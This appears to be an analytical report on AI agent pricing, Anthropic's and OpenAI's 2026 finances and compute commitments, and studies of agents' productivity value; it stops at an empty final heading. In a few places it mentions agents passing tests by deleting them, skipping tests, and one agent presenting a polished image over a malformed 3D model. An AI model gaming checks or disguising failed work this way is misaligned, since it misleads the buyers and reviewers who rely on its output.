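Subscribers can use a Claude plan outside Anthropic's own apps. They can build agents with the Claude Agent SDK, a programming toolkit, run Claude Code from a script with the command "claude -p", or connect other companies' apps to the plan. A script can start a new job every few minutes, all day, so subscribers who use their plans this way come closest to the heavy users for whom a flat fee is a bargain.

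On May 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the SDK and "claude -p" would stop drawing on subscription limits from June 15 (Digital Applied, 2026). Subscribers would instead receive a monthly credit in dollars to spend at API rates, and would lose whatever they didn't use. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to take effect, saying it was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and would give notice before any new version.

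For now, the SDK, the command and third-party apps still count against a subscriber's ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October Anthropic tried a gentler approach, leaving those limits alone and giving subscribers extra API credits: $100 a month on Max, $200 on Ultra and up to $500 on Team plans. The Max credit covers about 46 checkout fixes. Anyone who moves automated work to the API to use the credit will pay by usage once it runs out, roughly as they would have under the May proposal.

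A developer could go further and ban outside agent software from consumer plans. This would remove the most expensive users and keep the others on the developer's own harness, where it controls how well the agent uses the cache. But the people who write scripts around Claude are often the same programmers who persuade their employers to buy it, so Anthropic could lose future business customers if it imposed a ban. These programmers could also take their scripts to a rival that still allowed outside software.

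### Charging for time, cases or outcomes

Developers can charge for agent work in ways other than per-token or monthly fees. The table shows who loses money under each arrangement when an agent fails or uses more tokens than expected.

| The customer pays for | If the agent fails | If it uses too many tokens | The developer earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Customer loses | Customer loses | Agents use more tokens |
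| A flat plan with limits | Customer loses part of the allowance | Developer loses, up to the limit | Subscribers use less of their plan |
| Seats plus tokens | Customer loses | Customer loses | More employees join and use more |
| Session-hours plus tokens | Customer loses | Customer loses | Sessions run longer and use more |
| Resolved cases | Developer loses | Developer loses | More cases count as resolved |
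| Completed outcomes | Developer loses | Developer loses | Agents meet the agreed test cheaply |

Anthropic already charges $0.08 per session-hour, on top of tokens, for Managed Agents, a service in which it runs the harness for the customer. It doesn't charge for time the agent spends waiting for a message or an approval. If the checkout fix took an hour, this would raise the bill from $2.16 to $2.24. OpenAI rents out the computers on which agents run code, at prices from $0.09 an hour for the smallest to $5.76 for the largest. Charges like these pay for machines and barely change the developer's incentives. A price based on time alone would change them a lot, because the developer would save money by using fewer tokens but earn more when the agent was slow.

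Charging per resolved case suits customer service, where a company handles thousands of similar requests. Suppose a developer earns $1 for each complaint its agent settles and spends $0.30 on each attempt. If the agent settles 60 complaints out of 100, the developer takes in $60 and spends $30. If it settles only 25, the developer loses $5. The company pays nothing for failures, so the developer has a strong reason to improve the agent. The developer also has a reason to count doubtful cases as resolved. Unless the contract defines a resolved case, a shopper who gives up and closes the chat looks much like one whose problem is solved.

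The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Lauricella that he expects Anthropic's subscriptions to disappear and metered use to give way to a "completed task model". He also described this model as a price per task requested, which is different. If customers pay per request, the developer bears the added cost when a task runs longer than expected, but customers still pay for failed tasks. If they pay only for completed tasks, the developer bears the cost of failures as well.

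There's a good case for moving the risk of unexpectedly high costs from customers to developers through fixed prices. A small firm with ten jobs a month can't tell whether one of them will cost 30 times as much as expected, while a developer with millions of jobs can predict the average quite well. But fixed prices bring back the problem of heavy users in another form. If a developer charges $4 for any completed repair, customers will send it the repairs they expect to be hard and pay by usage for the easy ones, at $2 each. The developer then loses money at $4, even if that price would have covered the average repair.

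The parties also need to agree on what counts as finished. For code they could use tests, but an agent can pass a test by deleting it or by writing a repair that fails three weeks later. Checking for this takes the customer time, and someone has to pay to resolve disputes. Outcome pricing is therefore likely to spread first where success is easy to check. Rolfes's prediction about subscriptions looks too strong for now, since Anthropic added API credits to several of its plans in October 2026.

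### Whether metering rewards waste

A common complaint about metered prices is that customers pay developers for waste. If the agent in the checkout example keeps reopening the same files and makes 60 calls instead of 40, its bill rises from $2.16 to about $3.24. The customer pays Anthropic about a dollar more and gets nothing for it. The repair experiments by Bai and colleagues suggest that such waste is common.

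Developers still have reasons to avoid making agents wasteful. Wasted tokens use up chips that could serve other customers, and buyers who compare the cost of a finished task may leave. Anthropic advertises its cost per task. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's claim that Opus 5.5 reduced what customers pay per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

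Most of that 40% saving may have come from lower prices. Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens of input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input. The checkout fix would have cost $3.15 on Opus 5, including the charge for saving text, so the same tokens cost 31% less on Opus 5.5. To reach 40%, the new model would have to use only about an eighth fewer tokens. The split between lower prices and fewer tokens would differ for jobs with more output or less caching. Still, the 40% figure is better evidence that Anthropic competes on price than that its agents now use far fewer tokens.

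Revenue can rise even as tasks get cheaper. Rolfes cites July figures from Vercel, a company that gives web developers access to many models. Its average price per token fell by 13.6%, but customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more in total. An AI developer whose customers respond this way can profit from cutting waste.

Competition does less to hold down costs that customers don't notice. GitHub's automatic code review has several levels of effort, and in September 2026, less than four months after Copilot moved to credits, GitHub raised the default from Lite to Balanced. Customers who wanted to stay on Lite had to select it. If Balanced uses more credits, as its name suggests, GitHub will earn more from every customer who exceeds the included allowance and never looks at the setting. Balanced may well find more faults, though, and be worth the money.

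A company that runs the same job ten thousand times can try two agents and keep the cheaper one, so an agent's developer can't overcharge it for long. A programmer who asks for a single unusual repair has no second run to compare it with. A flat plan protects that programmer better against waste. But the developer then saves money on every token the agent doesn't use, so it gains if the agent stops early, skips a test or hands the work to a weaker model.

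## What agent work costs to serve

Anthropic charges $2.16 for the checkout fix, but it doesn't publish what the fix costs to run. Recent estimates of developers' margins on running models range from about 30% to almost 90%, which would put the cost between 24 cents and $1.51. The estimates differ partly because they count different costs.

### Serving, training, free use and staff

Running a trained model is called inference. Developers need chips for inference, which serves both paying customers and people on free plans, and for training new models. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. By contrast, a company that sells ordinary software can often add a user for almost nothing.

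Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product. Suppose a developer takes in $100 million and spends $30 million on inference for paying customers, $20 million on inference for free users, $40 million on training, and $25 million on staff and everything else. Its gross margin is 70% if free use counts as marketing and 50% if it counts as a cost of delivery. After inference and training, $10 million is left, and after staff and other costs the company loses $15 million.

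OpenAI's margin depends heavily on whether the cost of serving free users is counted. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and about $4 billion for free ones. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that gives a margin of about 66% if only paying users are counted and about a third if all users are. They also suspect that OpenAI's reported marketing costs for early 2025 included inference for free users, because those costs were $2 billion in six months, compared with $300 million in all of 2024.

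ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so each free user cost OpenAI only about $5 a year. Free agents would cost much more. One checkout fix a week would cost $112 a year at Anthropic's prices. Even if serving it costs 30% of that, the developer would spend about $34 a year on each user. Developers therefore have good reason to limit free use of agents tightly unless someone else pays for it.

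Anthropic's prospectus gives a single figure of $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which covers both training and serving. Sacra warns that comparing revenue with this figure does not give a gross margin.

### Estimates of the margin

Sevilla and colleagues studied August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. They counted all the company's products because they had no separate figures for individual models. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. Staff, marketing and administration used up almost all of the gross profit.

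OpenAI also had a deal to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Standard accounting would count those payments as a cost of delivery, which would cut the margin to roughly 10%. Sevilla and colleagues left them out because they depend on how the two companies divide the profits, not on what the models cost to run.

Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information that Anthropic had a 40% gross margin in 2025. That implies the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference, against $4.5 billion of revenue. It spent another $4.1 billion on training.

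The LessWrong forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* works from the hardware to estimate what each token costs to produce, then compares that with Anthropic's API prices for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The estimated margins are 83–89%, but they depend on guesses about the models' sizes.

| Business and period | Estimated margin | Costs subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August–December 2025 | about 30% | Inference for paying and free users |
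| OpenAI, all of 2025 | about 66% | Inference for paying users only |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | 40% | Inference |
| Anthropic's API, 2026 | 83–89% | Inference, compared with list prices |

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on the last two rows. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of its third-quarter revenue. If all of that spending went to serving customers, the margin on compute was 42%, the lowest it could have been. The margin was 71% if half the spending went to training, and about 77% if 60% did, as in 2025.

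The 40% figure for 2025 is therefore out of date. For Anthropic as a whole to have a margin of 83–89%, training and other internal work would have to account for 70–80% of its compute spending. That's possible, but the LessWrong estimate uses list prices, and many customers pay less through subscriptions or discounts. A margin of 60–80% seems more likely, before subtracting the fees Anthropic pays its cloud partners.

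A developer with a high margin on inference can still lose money, because models go out of date quickly. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and then earned about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months that GPT-5 was its flagship model. Some of that research will have helped later models, so the comparison slightly understates GPT-5's return. But a developer that stopped training new models to save money would soon be selling a worse agent than its competitors.

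### Anthropic's loss and OpenAI's larger one

The table shows each company's results for the second and third quarters of 2026. The dollar figures for Anthropic's adjusted result are calculated from its margins.

| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | not published | not published |
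| Adjusted operating result | about $2.2 billion profit | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 | not published | not published |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion. The company, quoted by Rijo, attributes the rise in costs mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. It says the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

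Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But its revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure also fell, to $1.72. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that this figure had risen from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

Expensive short-term capacity could account for the whole fall. If it cost 50% more than long-term capacity, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts instead of $5.0 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute would then have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. Anthropic hasn't published the actual premium.

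Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

OpenAI, by contrast, spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, even on the adjusted measure. Its margin improved because revenue grew by almost half while costs grew by about a quarter. Its loss still increased because costs started much higher than revenue. Dina reported that the figures come from documents The Wall Street Journal saw.

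Different accounting methods can't explain the gap between the two companies. If OpenAI counted partners' sales in full, its revenue and costs would rise by the same amount and it would still have lost $10.9 billion. Its margin would be −78% on revenue of about $14 billion.

OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. The company also has far more free users than paying ones.

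### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In its November 2 filing, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over those 12 months, $2 billion less than the payments due, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff.

The totals have since gone up slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a November 10 amendment put the commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months and a total of $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after the first year, or $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales averaging about $200 billion a year over those 39 months, three times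 the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion is committed under contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that under other contracts Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as they deliver that capacity, so a late data center delays payment.

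Anthropic's total also leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on September 30, about twice what it owed for the next 12 months. This consisted of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received $91.6 billion from its public offering, after the banks fully exercised their option to buy extra shares, and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, both before fees. Adding these to the September figure gives about $264 billion.

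The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing. Some of their $26 billion will probably return to them as payment for Anthropic's infrastructure. These companies now have an interest in Anthropic's growth as both investors and suppliers, and if it stopped growing, both their investments and their sales would suffer.

### A 20% fall in revenue

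Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. If revenue had been 20% lower, at $13.6 billion, with the same costs, its operating loss would have been about $4.0 billion instead of $0.6 billion. Its adjusted margin would have fallen from 15% to about −6%.

Anthropic would suffer a fall of roughly that size if it lost its five largest customers, which supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra. Some costs would fall too. For instance, Anthropic would owe less to the cloud companies that resell Claude, which would reduce the loss by about $0.3 billion. It could also stop renewing short-term compute, though probably not within the same quarter.

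Anthropic could also move chips from training to serving customers, but this would help only if customers were waiting for capacity. In a shortage, this would save the company from buying expensive short-term compute. If demand were falling, Anthropic would have no extra customers to use the chips and would still have to pay for them.

### The case for better margins

Anthropic expects its costs to fall as it starts using its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct. Nolan reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term, replacing all of it would have saved about $1.7 billion in the third quarter, enough to turn the operating loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion.

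Computing for agents is also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This suggests that a given task needs about 43% less computing than it did a year earlier.

Developers may have to pass those savings on to customers. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* argues that better-funded rivals could put heavy pressure on Anthropic by accepting a 30% margin on inference. If a checkout fix costs 65 cents to serve, a developer earns a 70% margin by charging $2.16, but it would have to cut the price to 93 cents to match a rival that accepts 30%. Matching rivals in this way would leave Anthropic much less money for training. Scarce capacity discourages such a price war, because a developer that can't serve all its customers gains little from attracting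 more. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

Anthropic has so far been able to finance its expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing one part of this expansion, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply in 2026. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the investors. If the payments stop, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and must cover up to $29 billion of certain lenders' losses.

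One group of lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who also get repaid last, demanded 8.5%. Investors were therefore willing to take some risk on Anthropic directly, but only $4.5 billion of the debt was unprotected. Broadcom's support is also likely to be least valuable when lenders need it. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had fallen, the chips would probably sell for less and Broadcom's own sales would be weak.

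### The case that a pause would be dangerous

Much of Anthropic's revenue is uncontracted, so customers can leave while the company still has to pay for the cloud capacity it has committed to. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) argues that these commitments could therefore put huge pressure on margins if demand slows.

Anthropic must also order capacity before it knows how much it will need. Its finance chief, Rao, explains in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes. For example, revenue growing by 10% a month is 3.1 times as high after a year, compared with only 1.8 times at 5% a month. A company that ordered capacity for 10% growth would have far too much if growth were 5%.

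Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. This means it tries to commit only to what it could afford if demand were lower than in about nine out of ten forecast outcomes. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute suggests that Anthropic did order cautiously and then needed more than it had secured. But its commitments are now so large that even the low case may require a lot of growth.

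The share sale gives Anthropic several years to adjust. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would total about $288 billion. Over the same period, Anthropic would owe about $452 billion on its commitments and need about $77 billion for staff and other costs, assuming it kept spending about $4.5 billion a quarter on everything except compute, stock-based pay and donations. The shortfall would be about $241 billion, slightly less than the $264 billion it has available. If revenue fell by 20% and stayed there, the shortfall would be about $298 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money before the end of 2030.

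Both projections leave out the extra $150–175 billion of estimated payments, which would make things worse. They also assume that Anthropic doesn't end any contracts early, though doing so would help. Even if Anthropic got through 2030 with flat sales, it would have about $449 billion of commitments left and almost no cash. Lenders would expect this years earlier and charge more or refuse to lend. Several years without growth are therefore a much greater danger to Anthropic than a weak quarter or two.

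OpenAI is more exposed to a short pause than Anthropic. Anthropic's operations currently bring in cash, while OpenAI is losing about $10.9 billion a quarter before stock-based pay and would probably need to raise more money from investors just as its growth stopped.

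## Whether agents are worth their price to buyers

Revenue from agents will last only if buyers gain more than they spend. In most of the larger 2026 studies of software work, programmers with agents complete about 25% to 50% more code changes, although much of the extra code never ends up in a released product. There is less evidence for other kinds of work, and it is less favourable.

### The buyer's sum

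A buyer gains if the labour an agent saves is worth more than the combined cost of tokens, checking, correcting failed work and errors that nobody catches. In the checkout example, suppose a programmer costs the employer $90 an hour and would need an hour to make the fix by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result, which costs $30, and the tokens cost $2.16. If the agent fails one time in five and the programmer then does the whole job by hand, that adds $18 on average. If one fix in a hundred contains a missed error that costs the shop $1,000, that adds another $10. The total is $60.16, so the employer saves about $30 per fix.

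| What changes | Cost with the agent | Saving compared with $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60.16 | $29.84 |
| The token bill doubles | $62.32 | $27.68 |
| Three fixes in a hundred contain a costly error | $80.16 | $9.84 |
| The agent fails half the time | $87.16 | $2.84 |
| Requesting and checking take 40 minutes | $90.16 | −$0.16 |

The token price hardly matters here, and whether the agent is worth using depends on how often it fails and how long its work takes to check. The token price matters much more when agents run for hours on jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, because they save little labour to offset the bill. The $30 is a real gain only if the programmer does something useful with the time saved.

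### METR's trials

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had sped them up.

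METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where agents help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

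The refusals show strong demand for agents among programmers, but they are weaker evidence that buyers get a return. Developers in the 2025 trial also liked their tools, yet they misjudged the effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. And employees who refuse to give up an agent usually don't pay for it themselves.

### Larger studies inside companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers and found that code completion, an older technology than agents, increased the number of tasks developers finished by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Code completion only suggests the next few lines, though, and most studies of agents have had to do without random assignment.

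In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's own engineers. They measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes accepted into a project. They used the output of engineers who never used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI to predict the output of colleagues who were using either agent in early January 2026. Through April, the users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over the four months. When the researchers tested a made-up start date in October 2025, they found no effect, as expected.

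Engineers using Copilot CLI gained about twice as much as those using Claude Code. This comparison needs more caution than the overall result, because the authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the engineers may have used the two agents for different work. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft told most of its engineers they would lose Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI. Anthropic lost that business even though engineers had merged more code in the weeks they used its agent.

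*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, has more detail on costs. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company did not limit their token use. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and the company reached its target only in the tenth month.

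Agents explain only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that agents multiplied output by 1.46. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use agents more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that the gain grows with use and that these methods understate it.

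Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If agents did increase pull requests by a factor of 1.46, they accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests per month, and each extra one cost about $61 in tokens. That equals 41 minutes of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, which looks like a good price given that the median change was 61 lines.

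But the $61 excludes the cost of checking. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, and the company had to undo changes at the same rate as before. The company limited its checking costs but may have accepted a greater risk of missed errors, some of which could take years to appear.

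The gain also varied with the age of the code, from 44% in projects started since 2022 to a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Many large companies depend mainly on old code, and few give their staff unlimited tokens, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### More code than finished software

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete and both main kinds of agent wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (small recorded changes), but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

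The researchers attribute the drop to the work people still have to do: deciding what to build, reviewing the code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, each unit of code would need a fixed amount of human effort. At 0.25, producers can replace a little of that effort with extra code, but most of the code still has to wait for a person.

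Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. Most had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't risen. The data leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers would expect to benefit.

These findings are a reason to discount the figures that AI companies publish about themselves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the Google chief executive's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, but distinguishes such disclosures from evidence of an effect. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this would more than double a researcher's output if each line were as good and as concise as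 before, though some of his colleagues disagree. The gap between lines of code and releases on GitHub is a reason to doubt that each line is as good and as concise.

Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code. It used AI models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to Codex would have taken without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less.

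Workers' own estimates of how much AI increases their productivity are higher than most measured effects. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two can differ because an agent can quickly build something nobody needs, such as an unused dashboard. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, also found more positive results for perceived gains than for objective ones across the research on coding assistants. They counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses five, so the studies are hard to combine into one figure.

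### Paid freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether agents can do whole jobs without help. It uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. Human experts compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

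The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the current rate may be higher.

Even with a 15.8% acceptance rate, the agent would be a poor bargain for a client who sent it every project. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it used the full amount each time, each accepted project would cost $949, well above the average human price, and the client would still have to pay people for the other 84%. The true figure is lower because many runs cost less than the limit. A client could also do much better by sending the agent only suitable work. Early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

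Agents' work can also be hard to check. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client would have had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%, so a buyer who relied on AI to check this kind of work would have paid for many bad projects.

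### Surveys and the famous failure rates

Companies report modest returns from AI in surveys. Axios cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%. *Enterprise AI Costs Cut Programs at 89% of Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 2,002 chief information officers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 13% saw significant or transformative value, although 81% saw faster decisions. These surveys cover AI in general, not just agents, so a firm that bought chatbots for its whole staff counts the same as one with a successful coding agent. The 89% in Blake's title is the share of firms that cut or redesigned AI programmes over costs, and it comes from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software.

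The most widely repeated figure is that 95% of company AI pilots bring no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public AI projects. In the report, 60% of organisations had looked into custom-built business tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about a quarter succeeded. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so small or unmeasured gains counted as failures. The success rate was much higher for general-purpose chatbots.

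In June 2025, Gartner's analysts predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Alongside the forecast, Gartner published a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations were investing in agents, which didn't count cancellations. The forecast may still prove right. But cancelling four out of ten cheap experiments is normal for a new technology, and it would matter to developers' revenue only if the cancelled projects were large or the surviving ones stayed small.

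### The 2026 complaints about bills

In early 2026 some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called tokenmaxxing. *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* (龙) reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some set agents to hours of pointless research to climb an internal leaderboard. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months. Some of the waste came from routine work. In leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, obtained by Cox (2026) for *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, much of the firm's token use was attributed to people turning PDFs into slides.

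By June the same companies were cutting back. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month after an executive complained that the productivity gains were unclear. Meta and AT&T also set caps, and Amazon scrapped its own usage leaderboard, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In October Apple lowered the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026), though this report is brief and deserves some caution. AT&T cut the cost of advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending work to cheaper models.

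Most of these limits are generous. Uber's cap would pay for less than 17 hours of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, and it is well above the $856 that developers with unlimited tokens averaged in the study by He and colleagues. Apple's reduced allowance still comes to about $4,000 over 20 working days. Caps like these affect only the heaviest users, whether they are the most productive or the most wasteful.

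The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the press had exaggerated the problem. It reports that most had set hard limits, but that these varied enormously. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per employee per month, which some people used up in four days, while Stripe and Workday allowed about $2,000. A travel technology company started at $200 but allowed tens of thousands of dollars for some jobs. One airline had no general cap and instead included tokens in each project's budget, so that managers could weigh their cost against expected revenue. Heavy spenders are unusual among customers of Ramp, the expense-software company. The top 1% spend about $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median customer spends $136.

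Total spending rose even after most of the caps took effect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue grew from about $18 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third, despite Anthropic's price cuts. Growth slowed at Anthropic, and tighter budgets may be one reason. But revenue probably wouldn't have grown by almost half in a quarter if buyers in general had decided that agents weren't worth the money.

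### Why coding came first

Coding is clearly the largest market for agents, although SemiAnalysis's estimate that it supplies more than 70% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue looks too high. For that share to be right, the two companies would have needed about $12.8 billion of coding revenue between them in the second quarter, more than Anthropic's total revenue. Each part of a buyer's calculation of whether an agent is worth its price helps to explain why coding leads.

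Software can be tested automatically, so an agent can find many of its own mistakes before a person checks the work. The users are programmers, who can write a precise request, set up the tools and repair a half-finished job. Errors are also easier to undo, because a team can restore the earlier version if a commit breaks something. Restoring the code doesn't bring back leaked data or refund customers who paid the wrong price, but most faults never cause that kind of harm. Demirer and colleagues add that code has a regular structure and that models had plenty of it to learn from.

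No test can confirm that an agent reviewing a contract noticed every important clause, so a lawyer has to check its work. Suppose a review takes the lawyer two hours at $300 an hour. An agent does it in minutes, but the lawyer then spends 90 minutes checking, so the agent saves $150. If using the agent makes the lawyer miss one additional clause in every 200 contracts, at a cost of $50,000 each time, the expected loss is $250 per contract, and the agent isn't worth using even if it's free. It might still pay for itself on routine contracts where mistakes cost little.

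### Law, finance and customer service

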